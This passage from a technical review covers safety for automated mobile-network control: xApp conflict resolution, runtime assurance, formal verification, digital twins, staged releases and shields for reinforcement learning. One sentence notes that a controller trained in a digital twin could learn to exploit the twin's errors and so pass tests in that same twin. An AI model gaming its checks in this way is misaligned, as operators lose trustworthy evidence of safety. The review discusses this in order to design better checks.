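In one run, a phone's download speed swung by more than a factor of two. The researchers then made the platform reject the second xApp's commands whenever the two xApps clashed. The standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second over ten runs without this rule and 0.65 over ten runs with it. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but the runs varied so much that the increase could be due to chance.

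The rule made the network stable by ignoring one of the two goals. This may be acceptable when the ignored goal is an equal split, but less so when both controllers protect something essential. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) reported that, in an earlier simulation, managing conflicts significantly improved performance but slightly reduced reliability.

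Wadud and colleagues tried a more selective approach in a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 phones, where a coverage xApp and an energy xApp both controlled transmit power. Their software predicts the weakest signal in a cell by adding the requested power changes to the current value. It then allows for an error of 3.36 decibels, which covered 95 per cent of prediction errors in calibration runs.

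The operator's minimum in this test was −95 dBm, a measure of signal strength on which numbers closer to zero are stronger. Suppose the coverage xApp requests an increase of 1 decibel and the energy xApp a cut of the same size. The requests cancel out, so the predicted signal equals the current one, and the software does one of three things:

- At −91.64 dBm or stronger, even a large error would leave the signal above the minimum, so both commands go through.
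- Below −98.36 dBm, even a favourable error would leave it too weak, so the software blocks or shrinks the power cut.
- In between, it holds back the cut and waits for new measurements, for up to a second.

If the signal is still uncertain after that, the software allows as much of the cut as it predicts to be safe. At −92.5 dBm, for example, it would allow 14 per cent. The results were as follows:

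| Remedy | Download speed (megabits per second) | Energy used (joules) | Decisions with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Selective approach | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Both remedies improved all three measures, but even under the better one, the signal was too weak in more than half of the decisions. This is partly because the coverage xApp requests more power only when signals are already weak. Resolving a conflict also can't add coverage that the network lacks, and in 30 cases the signal would have stayed below the minimum even if every power cut had been blocked.

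The paper says its method has a statistical safety guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It promises that the software will let both commands through and the signal will then prove too weak in at most 5 per cent of cases. The software let both commands through in only 4.8 per cent of conflicts, so it would have stayed within the limit even if every one of those decisions had gone wrong. None of them did, which is better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

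Jointly optimising for conflicting controllers' goals can work better than granting one controller's request. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) simulated seven cells in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*. In the central cell, an energy xApp requested a transmit power of 0.01 watts and a throughput xApp requested about 40 watts. Higher power didn't reliably raise total throughput, because it also caused more interference in neighbouring cells. When the operator gave energy a low weight, the best setting was a little under 1 watt.

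The researchers measured each method's regret, which is how far its result fell short of the best possible combination of throughput and energy use. Averaged over seven energy weights and six levels of prediction error, normalised regret was 0.017 for their method, 0.053 for a fixed midpoint between the two requests, and 0.665 for always following the throughput xApp.

But the best compromise on average can still break a limit. The test set a minimum throughput and a maximum power, and the method met these targets only 74 per cent of the time. Always choosing the lowest power met both every time. The method also relied on a digital twin to predict results. When the twin was badly wrong about neighbouring cells, a version that kept using its predictions delivered about 53 megabits per second, while a version that fell back on a setting already proven on the simulated live network delivered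 about 64.

A compromise reached after the harm has begun still leaves customers with a period of poor service. In a simulation from *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), an energy xApp cut power and pushed throughput below its agreed minimum. The software took ten seconds to treat this as a conflict and choose a power level that restored both throughput and energy efficiency. Rolling back to the old setting involves the same delay, and that setting may no longer suit the network if neighbouring controllers have changed their own settings in the meantime.

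Suppressing conflicting combinations of applications can prevent the harm, at least for combinations that somebody has tested. Almohammedi and colleagues describe PACIFISTA, which tests applications in a sandbox, measures how badly they conflict and blocks combinations whose conflict exceeds a threshold. Operators could also schedule applications so that only those suited to current conditions are active, for example by keeping the energy controller off during a storm.

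As an example of negotiation, the review describes xApps that tell each other their intended actions and learn to choose them jointly. These xApps achieved higher throughput and dropped fewer packets than xApps working independently. However, suppliers have to design their products to cooperate and may have to reveal how those products work, which partly defeats the purpose of an open platform.

Commercial support has lagged behind the research. *Misconfiguration in O-RAN* (2024) found that no fast controller platform, open-source or commercial, could detect and resolve conflicts at the time. The O-RAN Alliance has since published a specification on the subject, according to *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025). O-RAN SC, a community that develops open-source O-RAN software, has a conflict manager that lets an xApp ask for guidance before it acts, but its supported use case is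 direct conflict. An operator shouldn't assume that its platform handles the other two types.

### When an approved decision becomes unsafe

A decision can also be safe when a check approves it and unsafe a few minutes later. Belter and Głąbowski propose a way to deal with this. They represent a decision *d* as three things:

*d* = (*a*, *α*, *δ*)

Here *a* is the action, *α* is the set of assumptions that must hold for the action to be safe, and *δ* is the set of dependencies, such as resources and other controllers. In their example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier. Applied to a town in the northern district, with illustrative details, the decision might look like this:

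| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Switch off the third carrier at the town's main site |
| Assumptions | Traffic stays below 30 per cent of capacity; the other carriers can serve everyone; no other controller needs the third carrier |
| Dependencies | The site's other carriers; the controller that plans capacity; the operator's service rules |

The decision is valid at time *t* if it passes this test:

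Valid(*d*, *t*) = (State(*t*) ⊨ *α*) ∧ (Dependencies(*t*) ≈ *δ*)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and", so the network's state must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must be unchanged or within acceptable limits.

Suppose the decision passes the test at 1:50. At 1:55, before the carrier goes off, the capacity controller forecasts a rise in traffic because a motorway is about to close, and it requests more capacity. The third assumption is now false, so the decision fails the test, although neither controller has made a mistake.

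The checking software, which Belter and Głąbowski call a runtime assurance layer, could accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or roll it back if the carrier were already off. In their example, it modifies the action by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off. This saves some energy and keeps the carrier available for the extra traffic.

The modified action needs its own check. Lower power shrinks a carrier's coverage area, so a farmhouse at the edge could still lose its signal even though the town keeps its capacity.

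The layer chooses among these responses by comparing the controllers' priorities, the possible harm, how easily it could reverse the action, and the time available. If time runs out, it rejects the lower-priority action. As with an unanswered pause point, that default is unsafe when the action would restore service, so the operator would have to make sure such an action never has the lower priority.

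A check for interference could easily run out of time on O-RAN's fast platform, where a whole cycle takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. If a cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, the decision takes 60 and execution takes 20, the check has 20 milliseconds left. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, since *N* controllers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 19,900 for 200 controllers. Belter and Głąbowski propose reducing the work by mapping dependencies and checking only the controllers connected to the current decision. Slower analysis could update the map in the background.

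Belter and Głąbowski propose this architecture but do not evaluate it experimentally. There are no results on how many unsafe decisions it would catch, how many safe ones it would block or whether it would be fast enough. An operator can use the proposal to design a safety case, but can't cite it as evidence that a conflict check works.

### How to find out what a controller assumes

The hardest part of the proposal is filling in *α*, because a neural network or a language model contains no list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining four sources:

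- The operator's own rules, such as a minimum capacity for each site, apply whatever the model does.
- A record of the conditions in which the controller made its decision shows what has changed since.
- Explanation methods estimate which measurements influenced the decision most.
- The controller's history shows the conditions in which similar decisions turned out well or badly.

When these sources leave gaps, the layer would at first treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. It could relax this restriction as evidence accumulates. Deciding which conditions are relevant is difficult. Traffic changes from minute to minute, so the layer would cancel almost every decision if it counted every change, but it could miss a change that makes an action dangerous if it counted only a few.

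A record of conditions also contains only what somebody measured. Suppose the farmhouse can normally use either of two carriers, and the energy controller has switched one of them off every night for hundreds of nights with good results. One night another controller switches off the second carrier for maintenance. If nothing in the record links the farmhouse to that carrier, every listed assumption still holds, and the layer approves an action that leaves the house without a signal. The operator could prevent this without an explanation of either model by requiring that every inhabited place keep at least one working carrier, whichever controllers are involved. Applying that rule would require an accurate coverage map.

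## Can an action be tested before it reaches the live network?

A rule that every village must keep a working carrier helps only if the operator can tell, before an action takes effect, whether the action would break it. To check, the operator can prove from the network's configuration that a property will still hold, forecast the effects in a digital twin, or make the change at a few sites and watch the results. A proof is reliable but can answer only narrow questions. A twin can cover much more, including radio signals, but its forecasts may be wrong. A trial shows what the real network does, but it may harm some customers.

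### Proving that emergency traffic has a path

Formal verification turns a network's configuration into logical statements and checks whether a property follows from them. Suppose a base station connects to router R1 and an emergency call centre to router R4. Traffic normally travels through R2, with R3 as the backup. The operator wants to prove that emergency traffic still has a path after any single link fails.

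Let *u*₁₂ be true when the link between R1 and R2 works, and define the other links in the same way. Emergency traffic arrives if

Arrives = (*u*₁₂ ∧ *u*₂₄) ∨ (*u*₁₃ ∧ *u*₃₄)

where ∨ means "or". A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, which here is a case with at most one broken link in which the traffic doesn't arrive. Blocking both routes takes at least two broken links, so there is no counterexample, and this proves the property.

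Suppose an engineer added a filter to R3 that drops emergency traffic and forgot to remove it. That rules out the backup route, so the formula shrinks to *u*₁₂ ∧ *u*₂₄. The solver finds a counterexample, a break between R1 and R2. Monitoring would probably have missed the filter, because no emergency traffic passes through R3 on an ordinary day.

An engineer could check this small network by hand. But a network with 1,000 links has 500,501 possible combinations of up to two failed links, and a solver can cover all of them without trying each one.

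The proof applies only to failures that the model includes. If both of R1's links run through the same duct, a digger can cut them together, although the model treats the two cuts as separate failures. Verification also checks only the properties that someone has listed. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put 16 deliberate errors into copies of a university network's configuration. The verifier missed some of them until the researchers added more checks.

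Radio behaviour is harder to verify this way. A router's forwarding table either contains an entry for a packet or doesn't, and the configuration largely determines which. A phone's signal also depends on hills, walls, interference and the phone's location, none of which appear in a configuration file. The operator could prove that its coverage map shows a working carrier for every village, but the proof would be only as accurate as the map. If the energy controller switched off the village's carrier, emergency traffic would still have a path from R1 to R4, but no call from the village would reach R1.

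### When the verifier is wrong

Even for routers, a verifier's model may not match the equipment. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) connected three routers in a line and gave the same configuration to Batfish, a widely used open-source verifier, and to the manufacturer's own router software. In Batfish's model, the middle router dropped traffic to the first, but in the real software every router could reach every other. Batfish had ignored an address because its model required two configuration commands to be in the opposite order, and it had rejected another valid command as a syntax error.

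This mistake produced a false alarm, which wastes some of an engineer's time. The opposite mistake, proving that a path exists when it doesn't, could lead to deaths. Neither is unusual. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) compared three well-known verification tools with real router software and found errors in the models of all three.

Many operators can't use these tools. Krentsel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from production routers, and it failed to parse any of them because they contained unsupported features. Only nine of the 30 network engineers they surveyed had ever tried verification.

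Krentsel and colleagues propose running the manufacturers' software on ordinary servers, an approach called emulation, and verifying the forwarding tables it produces. An emulated copy of a 30-router part of Google's network settled in about three minutes. *REAL* (2026) describes an emulator that can handle larger networks, running 4,500 nodes on four servers.

But each run covers only one combination of failures. At three minutes each, the 500,501 combinations above would take nearly three years to run one after another. Emulation also misses faults in the physical hardware, and a single run may miss problems that depend on the timing of messages. On Google's network, a mismatch between two manufacturers' timers once led to tens of minutes of severe congestion after a major link was cut.

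Another approach keeps the logical model but lets an AI agent correct it. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) compared a verifier's model with a trusted reference in hundreds of scenarios. In each comparison, they checked whether the model allowed the routes in the reference and whether it allowed any others. A coding agent then corrected the model wherever the two differed. The agent added three missing features for $19 to $42 per run, and each final model passed between 544 and 648 tests.

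In five of the six runs, a second agent wrote new tests that exposed errors in a model that had passed all the earlier ones. The researchers note that errors may still remain when this agent can't produce any more new tests. Batfish was the reference for two of the three features, so the new model could also have inherited Batfish's mistakes.

### Testing changes written by agents

A verifier can also check an agent's work before it reaches a router. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) gave agents 231 broken configurations to repair, some for networks with hundreds of routers. The faults affected less than 1 per cent of configuration lines on average but violated up to half of a network's requirements. A typical requirement is that router A can reach a certain address.

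The researchers treated these requirements like software unit tests, so a repair could make a failing requirement pass or a passing one fail. The percentages below are out of all requirements that failed before the repair, after it, or both.

| Model | Could consult the verifier | Requirements fixed | Requirements newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
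| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Access to the verifier cut new damage by about 70 per cent for GPT-5 mini and by half for Qwen. Stronger models would probably fix more, but the safety benefit doesn't depend on a highly capable agent. An operator could also reject every change that breaks a requirement, which would reduce the last column to zero but protect only the listed requirements. The experiment couldn't detect other damage, because the researchers scored the repairs with the same verifier and requirements that the agents had consulted.

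In *Towards Agentic Test-Driven Quality Assurance for 6G Networks*, Tranoris, Agko and colleagues (2026) propose using an agent to derive the tests for a new service. They borrow the method from software engineering, where programmers write the tests before the program. One agent helps the customer complete an intent, a second turns the intent into orders for network services, and a third derives tests of the result, such as whether delay stays within a maximum. If a test fails, the system tries to correct the service.

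So far, the researchers have evaluated only the conversation with the customer. They asked 13 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to put together a week-long sports video service within a budget. Five models chose the right four products, but only one also got the cost and dates right and produced a valid order. They have no results yet on how many faulty services the tests would catch. Because the tests and the orders come from the same intent, a village missing from the intent would be missing from both.

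### Forecasting with a digital twin

A digital twin can estimate effects that formal verification can't, such as how download speeds will change when a carrier is switched off. *Network Digital Twin for 6G and Beyond* (2025) describes a twin of the radio access network (RAN) as a layered software platform that mirrors the base stations and their surroundings in close to real time. The twin receives a stream of measurements from the network and also stores them so that engineers can replay past situations with different settings.

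Working digital twins of networks are still scarce. In *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network*, Costa, Zhou and Granelli (2025) describe building a twin of a real 5G network in a laboratory and note that very few others had gone beyond theory.

One measure of a twin's accuracy is its average error in signal strength. *oneTwin* (2026) defines the "twin-to-reality gap" over a set of locations, which for *n* locations can be written as

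Gap = (1/*n*) Σ |predicted signal − measured signal|

An average can hide a dangerous error. If a digital twin is wrong by 1 decibel at 99 locations and by 20 decibels in one village, its average error is only 1.19 decibels. The operator should therefore also report the largest errors, and the error at each place where a wrong forecast could leave people without service.

A twin can also match today's measurements for the wrong reasons. In *OpenTwin*, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) built a twin that finds simulator settings that would reproduce a network's measurements, then adjusts its output as new measurements arrive. Across networks of 4 to 16 cells, this adjustment reduced the median error from 14.4–34.9 per cent to 2.7–6.5 per cent.

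But a small error didn't mean that the twin had found the right settings. In one test, the researchers searched for settings that better fitted the measurements, and the error fell from 18.9 to 10.3 per cent. Only about four of the 11 numerical settings moved closer to their true values, while the rest moved further away. This matters because the energy controller needs a forecast of what will happen after a change. One group of settings might place the village's phones within reach of a second site, while another puts a hill in the way. Both could fit the measurements as long as the village's own carrier is on, but they would give opposite forecasts for switching it off.

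Digital twins also become less accurate as the network changes. Almohammedi and colleagues describe a conflict resolver that keeps a running average of the gap between its twin's predictions and the observed results, and falls back on a proven setting when the twin is badly wrong. In their simulation, with a 10-decibel error in the twin, this fallback reduced regret from 11.19 to 0.55.

### Why a forecast is not permission

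Suppose a twin forecasts a signal of −92 dBm at the farmhouse after a carrier is switched off, and the operator's minimum is −95 dBm. If the twin's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 decibels, there is a 31 per cent chance that the real signal will be too weak. Before acting, the operator needs to know how large the errors usually are and decide how much risk to accept.

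OpenTwin includes a gate that makes this decision for each action. It puts a range around the forecast and approves the action only if the whole range lies within the operator's safety limits. After each decision, it adjusts the width of the range:

*q*(*t* + 1) = max(0, *q*(*t*) + *γ*(*m*(*t*) − *α*))

Here *q* is the distance from the forecast to each end of the range, *γ* sets the size of the adjustments, and *α* is the error rate the operator accepts. The variable *m* is 1 if the real result fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). With *α* = 0.1, each miss increases *q* by 0.9*γ* and each hit decreases it by 0.1*γ*. One miss therefore balances nine hits, so in the long run about one result in ten falls outside the range.

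In simulations where traffic conditions changed, an energy-saving xApp with this gate saved up to 6.1 per cent of energy, and the gate approved no unsafe actions. Without the gate, the xApp saved 11.1 per cent but broke the safety limits in about one decision in nine. An operator could reasonably accept the smaller saving to avoid those violations.

The guarantee is harder to use in a safety case than these results suggest:

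- It limits unsafe approvals as a share of all decisions, including refusals. In a separate test with *α* = 0.3, 92.3 per cent of approved actions proved safe, so about one in 13 did not.
- The amount of test data limits how small *α* can be. With 39 periods of normal operation to learn from, the gate could certify an error rate of 2.5 per cent at best. A rate of 1 in 6,000 would take 5,999 periods.
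- The limits may leave out the people who are harmed. The paper's example of a safety limit covers only phones that the network is serving.

The village would be a particular problem for the gate, which assumes that when a cell goes off, a neighbouring cell can reach its phones. No other cell can reach the phones in the village. The gate relies on a quick formula because simulating eight seconds of a four-cell network took about two minutes. When a cell with traffic goes off, the formula moves that traffic to the least busy neighbouring cell and lowers the phones' signal quality by a fixed amount.

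Approval also doesn't guarantee that an action takes effect. In the researchers' test network, some base-station software reported that a command had succeeded when nothing had changed. The researchers therefore check the part of the base station that carries out each action to confirm that it took effect.

Some designs leave the final decision to a person. TM Forum's *Operationalizing intent-based autonomy at Level 4+* describes a demonstration, led by the equipment maker Nokia, in which agents proposed repairs and tested them in a twin, but a person had to approve them. This helps if the engineer knows something that isn't in the twin, such as that the village has no other carrier, but an engineer who sees only the twin's forecast has little reason to disagree with it.

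### What 3GPP specifies for testing models

Before a learned controller makes any decisions, the operator can test its model. 3GPP covers this in TS 28.105, whose European edition is ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). Al-Kanani and Yao (2025), in *AI/ML Management*, list five phases in a model's life:

1. Training produces the model.
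2. Testing measures its performance on test data.
3. Emulation runs it in a trial environment.
4. Deployment installs it in the network.
5. Inference is its normal use, when it makes predictions or decisions.

In a draft revision of the testing clause, 3GPP lets the party that requested a model ask for retraining if the model's test performance is unacceptable or misses preset requirements. A draft on emulation for Release 19 notes that a digital twin does not affect users, unlike emulation through the live network. It recommends that operators be able to choose the environment and set the scope and length of the trial. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025) reports that Release 19 also extends model management to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

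These procedures provide for testing but do not specify the tests. The survey *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control* (2026) points out that 3GPP's documents define evaluation methods rather than ready-made benchmarks, and finds that most simulated radio networks lack a complete test protocol with fixed tasks and baselines. Two operators could follow TS 28.105, test similar energy controllers on very different data and both report a pass. A safety case should therefore include the test data, the pass mark and the reasons for choosing them.

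O-RAN's Open Testing and Integration Centres also test whether products meet interface specifications and work in combination with other suppliers' products, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026). For learned controllers, *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) recommends starting in a simulator, moving to an emulator with real O-RAN interfaces, and then connecting the controller to a complete system. This sequence is good at finding broken connections between products, but it doesn't show that the controller will choose the right carriers.

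### Releasing a change in stages

The remaining uncertainty is a reason to start small. In a "canary" release, the operator makes a change at a few sites, compares them with similar sites that it left unchanged, and continues only if the results are good enough. In the Ericsson review *Autonomous network operations*, Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues (2026) expect autonomous networks to combine canary releases with automatic rollback criteria. They don't propose thresholds, so the operator has to work out what a small trial could detect.

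Suppose 20 sites carry 10,000 calls a night and normally drop 0.5 per cent of them, or 50 calls. The operator stops a change if more than 65 calls drop in a night. If dropped calls are independent, this rule would stop a harmless change on about 2 per cent of nights. A change that doubled the number of dropped calls would almost certainly trigger the rule on the first night, but one that raised the number by a fifth, to 60, would do so on only about one night in four.

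Emergency calls are much rarer. If the same sites carry five a night and 1 per cent fail, the operator can expect one failure every 20 nights, and could need months to notice that the rate had doubled. Automated test calls would provide more data without relying on real emergencies. Some should come from fixed devices in places such as the village.

Missing measurements should also stop the release, and engineers should test the rollback before the trial starts.

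A small trial can still mislead when sites depend on one another. If the energy controller switches off carriers at 20 scattered sites, their phones can move to neighbouring sites where every carrier is on. Once the controller runs everywhere, it will switch off carriers at those neighbouring sites too. A better trial would cover a whole cluster of sites and concentrate on the ones in the middle, because the controller also runs at all of their neighbours.

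Staged release also works better for a fixed change than for a controller. A new software setting does much the same thing at the thousandth site as at the first. A controller makes new decisions at every site every night, so the trial tests only a sample of them.

### When the checks repeat the controller's mistakes

Several checks provide much less protection if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a twin and a rule checker each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of dangerous plans will get past both. If both use the same coverage map and all their mistakes come from errors in it, they will miss the same 10 per cent. For example, a map that wrongly shows a second carrier in the village would cause errors in the controller, the twin and the rule checker.

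In many designs, an action and its test can share the same error, so the test misses it. *Real-World Applications of AI in LTE and 5G-NR Network Infrastructure* (2026) proposes digital twins both for training controllers and for validating their changes. A controller trained in a twin could learn to exploit the twin's errors, and its changes would then pass a test in the same twin. In the system that *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) describes, GPT-4 writes part of a router's configuration and also the specification for checking it. If the model misreads the request in the same way both times, the check will pass. The system partly makes up for this by showing the user examples of how different versions would behave.

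Testing against an independent model can expose some mistakes that two copies of the same model would share. In OpenTwin's fully simulated tests, the "live" network was a second run of the twin's own simulator with different random numbers. The researchers then connected the twin to 5G software that shared none of its code. In steady conditions, average errors stayed between 0.2 and 4.9 per cent, which is much stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same simulator. However, the two systems had only four measurements in common, all of traffic and load rather than coverage.

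Researchers can test a check by deliberately introducing faults. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues changed the traffic partway through eight runs, and the twin raised an alarm for five of the changes. It was already updating itself when another change occurred, and it adapted to the remaining two without an alarm. On real radio equipment, they tested the gate with progressively larger reductions in signal strength and a minimum download speed of 30 megabits per second. The gate approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused 35 and 40. When the researchers bypassed the gate, the 40-decibel reduction lowered the speed below the minimum, while the 35-decibel reduction left it just above.

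An operator could test the energy controller's checks in the same way. It could remove the village's second carrier from the real coverage data but leave it on the map, delay measurements by an hour, or report a failed site as idle. If the checks caught all 60 randomly chosen faults of one kind, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of such faults. The result would not apply to untested kinds of fault. People who did not build the controller should therefore choose the faults, drawing on past outages. At least one check should use data that neither the controller nor the twin has used, such as signal measurements taken in the village itself.

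## Can a learning controller be held within limits while it runs?

Testing actions before they take effect can't cover every situation a learning controller will meet, so the operator also has to limit the controller while it runs. The best-known design for this kind of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, comes from safety-critical machines such as aircraft.

### The Simplex design

Simplex has three parts:

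- An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A safe controller is simple enough to verify and usually performs worse.
- A monitor transfers control from the advanced controller to the safe one when danger approaches.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers on critical systems and to update controllers during operation. The design suits a safety case because the argument doesn't rest on the advanced controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought in which engineers spend most of their verification effort on the other parts, so that a company can certify a controller too complex to verify directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only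 has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It needn't do the advanced controller's job, so the safe controller paired with the energy controller doesn't have to save any energy.

The monitor has to switch early, because the safe controller needs time to act. Let *x* be the measured load on the carriers that are still on, *r* the fastest rate at which the load might rise, *τ* the time from measurement to remedy, and *L* the limit. The monitor should switch when

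*x* + *rτ* ≥ *L*

If the limit is 80 per cent of capacity, load can rise by 5 percentage points a minute, and carriers need three minutes to restart, the monitor has to switch at 65 per cent when its data is fresh. If the data may be up to five minutes old, *τ* is eight minutes and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. With data up to 15 minutes old, the threshold would be below zero, so the controller could never safely switch off a carrier. The operator also has to justify its value for *r*, which a crowd leaving a stadium could easily exceed.

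### What a network can fall back on

Simplex normally requires advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation and show that the resulting system prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. But forecasts of radio coverage depend on the accuracy of the digital twin that produces them, whereas engineers can predict an aircraft's path from the laws of motion. Belter and Głąbowski add that network control is spread across many systems whose dependencies keep changing.

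An operator therefore has to choose a fallback that it trusts for other reasons:

| Fallback | Reason to trust it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every carrier on | Engineers planned the network to run this way | A carrier doesn't restart |
| A fixed schedule or rule | It has worked for years | Traffic is unlike the past |
| Extra capacity for the service at risk | Spare capacity absorbs most mistakes | Several services need it at once |
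| The last configuration | It worked recently | Conditions have changed |

Turning every carrier on is a good fallback for the energy controller. Antenna tilt and slicing have no obvious fallback, because almost any setting that helps some phones takes signal or capacity from others. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) used a rule-based fallback that needed about 2.6 times as many resources as the trained controller. A network might have room for one slice to fall back this way, but not for all of them.

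Rolling back to the last configuration can be the most dangerous choice. If the energy controller restores a town's carriers at 5:30 and a fault triggers a rollback at 7:30, the network returns to its night settings in the morning rush. *RANPilot* (2026) reports that AI functions in the RAN became much less accurate after routine hardware and software changes, because the new data no longer resembled their training data. A rollback is also a reconfiguration, so it could have the same effect on any model that has adapted to the newer settings. The operator should therefore check a rollback as carefully as any other action.

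In the classic design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that lets the advanced controller return and retrains it after its mistakes. Operators would want a way to restore the advanced controller, because otherwise a single false alarm would end energy saving permanently. To avoid frequent switching, the monitor could hand control to the safe controller when load reaches 65 per cent and return it only after load has stayed below 45 per cent for half an hour. Retraining, like any continued learning, would weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

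### Why a limit on the average isn't enough

Constrained reinforcement learning builds limits into the training itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a controller learns a policy, which is a way of choosing actions that earns high scores, called rewards. The constrained version also counts a cost, such as the share of phones without service. The goal is to

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

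where E means the expected value, an average over everything that might happen, and *d* is the limit. A common method puts a price *λ* on the cost and trains the controller to maximise

reward − *λ*(cost − *d*)

After each round, the software adjusts the price:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(measured average cost − *d*))

Here *η* sets the size of each adjustment to the penalty weight. With a limit of *d* = 0.01, *η* = 10 and a measured cost of 0.03, the weight rises by 0.2, so violations lower the controller's score more in the next round. When the cost is below the limit, the weight falls. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), this method guarantees that the limit is met only in expectation and only once training has converged, so customers have no such guarantee while the controller is still learning.

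Even a fully trained controller can meet the limit and cause a disaster. Consider two policies for a district with 10,000 phones:

| Policy | Most nights | Bad nights | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 phones lose service | None | 0.005 |
| B | Nobody loses service | All 10,000 phones lose service, one night in 200 | 0.005 |

Both policies have half the permitted cost, but B cuts off the whole district about twice a year. If B saves slightly more energy, training will favour it. Setting *d* to zero would rule out B in theory, but the operator might not notice the problem in time, because a 90-night trial has a 64 per cent chance of containing no bad night.

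Researchers often set limits on averages over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) limits lost packets and low throughput this way, and OnSlicing limits the expected average cost over a period such as 24 hours. Such limits may be reasonable for video, where good service later can make up for a short interruption, but later service can't make up for a failed emergency call.

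### How a shield differs

A shield checks each action and replaces the ones it considers unsafe. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, combine a shield with a reward that discourages high average delay. Their shield predicts the delay that would follow from the controller's proposal *a*. If the delay would be too long, it finds the closest acceptable alternative *a*′:

minimise ½‖*a*′ − *a*‖² subject to *C*(*s*, *a*′) ≤ *ω*

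Here *s* is the state of the network, *C* is the predicted delay and *ω* is the limit. Choosing the closest alternative keeps as much of the controller's plan as possible. The researchers report up to 93 per cent fewer violations of the delay limit than with the methods they compared it to.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 blocks of radio capacity. Delay for urgent traffic has reached 7.8 milliseconds, above the limit of 6, so a guard changes the controller's proposed allocation to 30 blocks for urgent traffic, 60 for broadband and 10 for simple connected devices. Total throughput may fall, but urgent traffic meets its limit again. The book recommends logging both the proposed action and the one the network carried out. This log would also help a safety case by showing how often the controller would have broken a limit without the guard.

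A shield would stop policy B if it recognised the action that cuts off the district. SafeSlice learns *C* from data, so its predictions may be least reliable in rare conditions, when they matter most. The rule that every village must keep a working carrier doesn't depend on such predictions.

When no alternative passes the check, *SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) keeps the current settings. This is sensible if those settings are good, but the system looks for a change only when service is already poor.

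### What the experiments found

*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from Ericsson and the Swedish university KTH, reported that fear of degraded service had kept learning controllers from adjusting antenna tilt in real networks. Most of the evidence on safeguards still comes from simulators and laboratories. Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, simulated energy saving in seven cells. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for network slicing on an indoor 5G network with 14 phones. The table compares these and two other systems with and without a safeguard. Each study defines violations differently, so violation rates are comparable only within a row.

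| Study | Setting | Safeguard | Violations without it | Violations with it | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Simulator | Limits on average cost in training | 83.8% | 0.7% | Energy saving falls from 66% to 41% |
| Liu and colleagues | Laboratory network | Switch to a rule-based fallback | 2.94% | 0.06% | Resource use barely changes |
| *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Laboratory network | Shield | 17.6% | 3.6% | Reward rises by about a quarter |
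| Al-Chaab and colleagues, urgent traffic | Simulator | Rollback | 11.2% | 6.8% | Throughput barely changes |

Every safeguard helped, but the operator may not need a learned controller at all. In Kumar's results, a simple rule that put cells to sleep at low load saved 57 per cent of the energy in normal traffic, with no violations. The learned controller did slightly better than the rule only in one of two heavy-traffic tests.

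Training conditions mattered even more. A version trained only on normal traffic broke the limits 0.04 per cent of the time in normal traffic but 47 per cent of the time in heavy traffic. An operator that tested it on quiet nights would not have seen the problem. Kumar's simulator can't show lost coverage, because a cell keeps 35 per cent of its capacity even in its deepest sleep.

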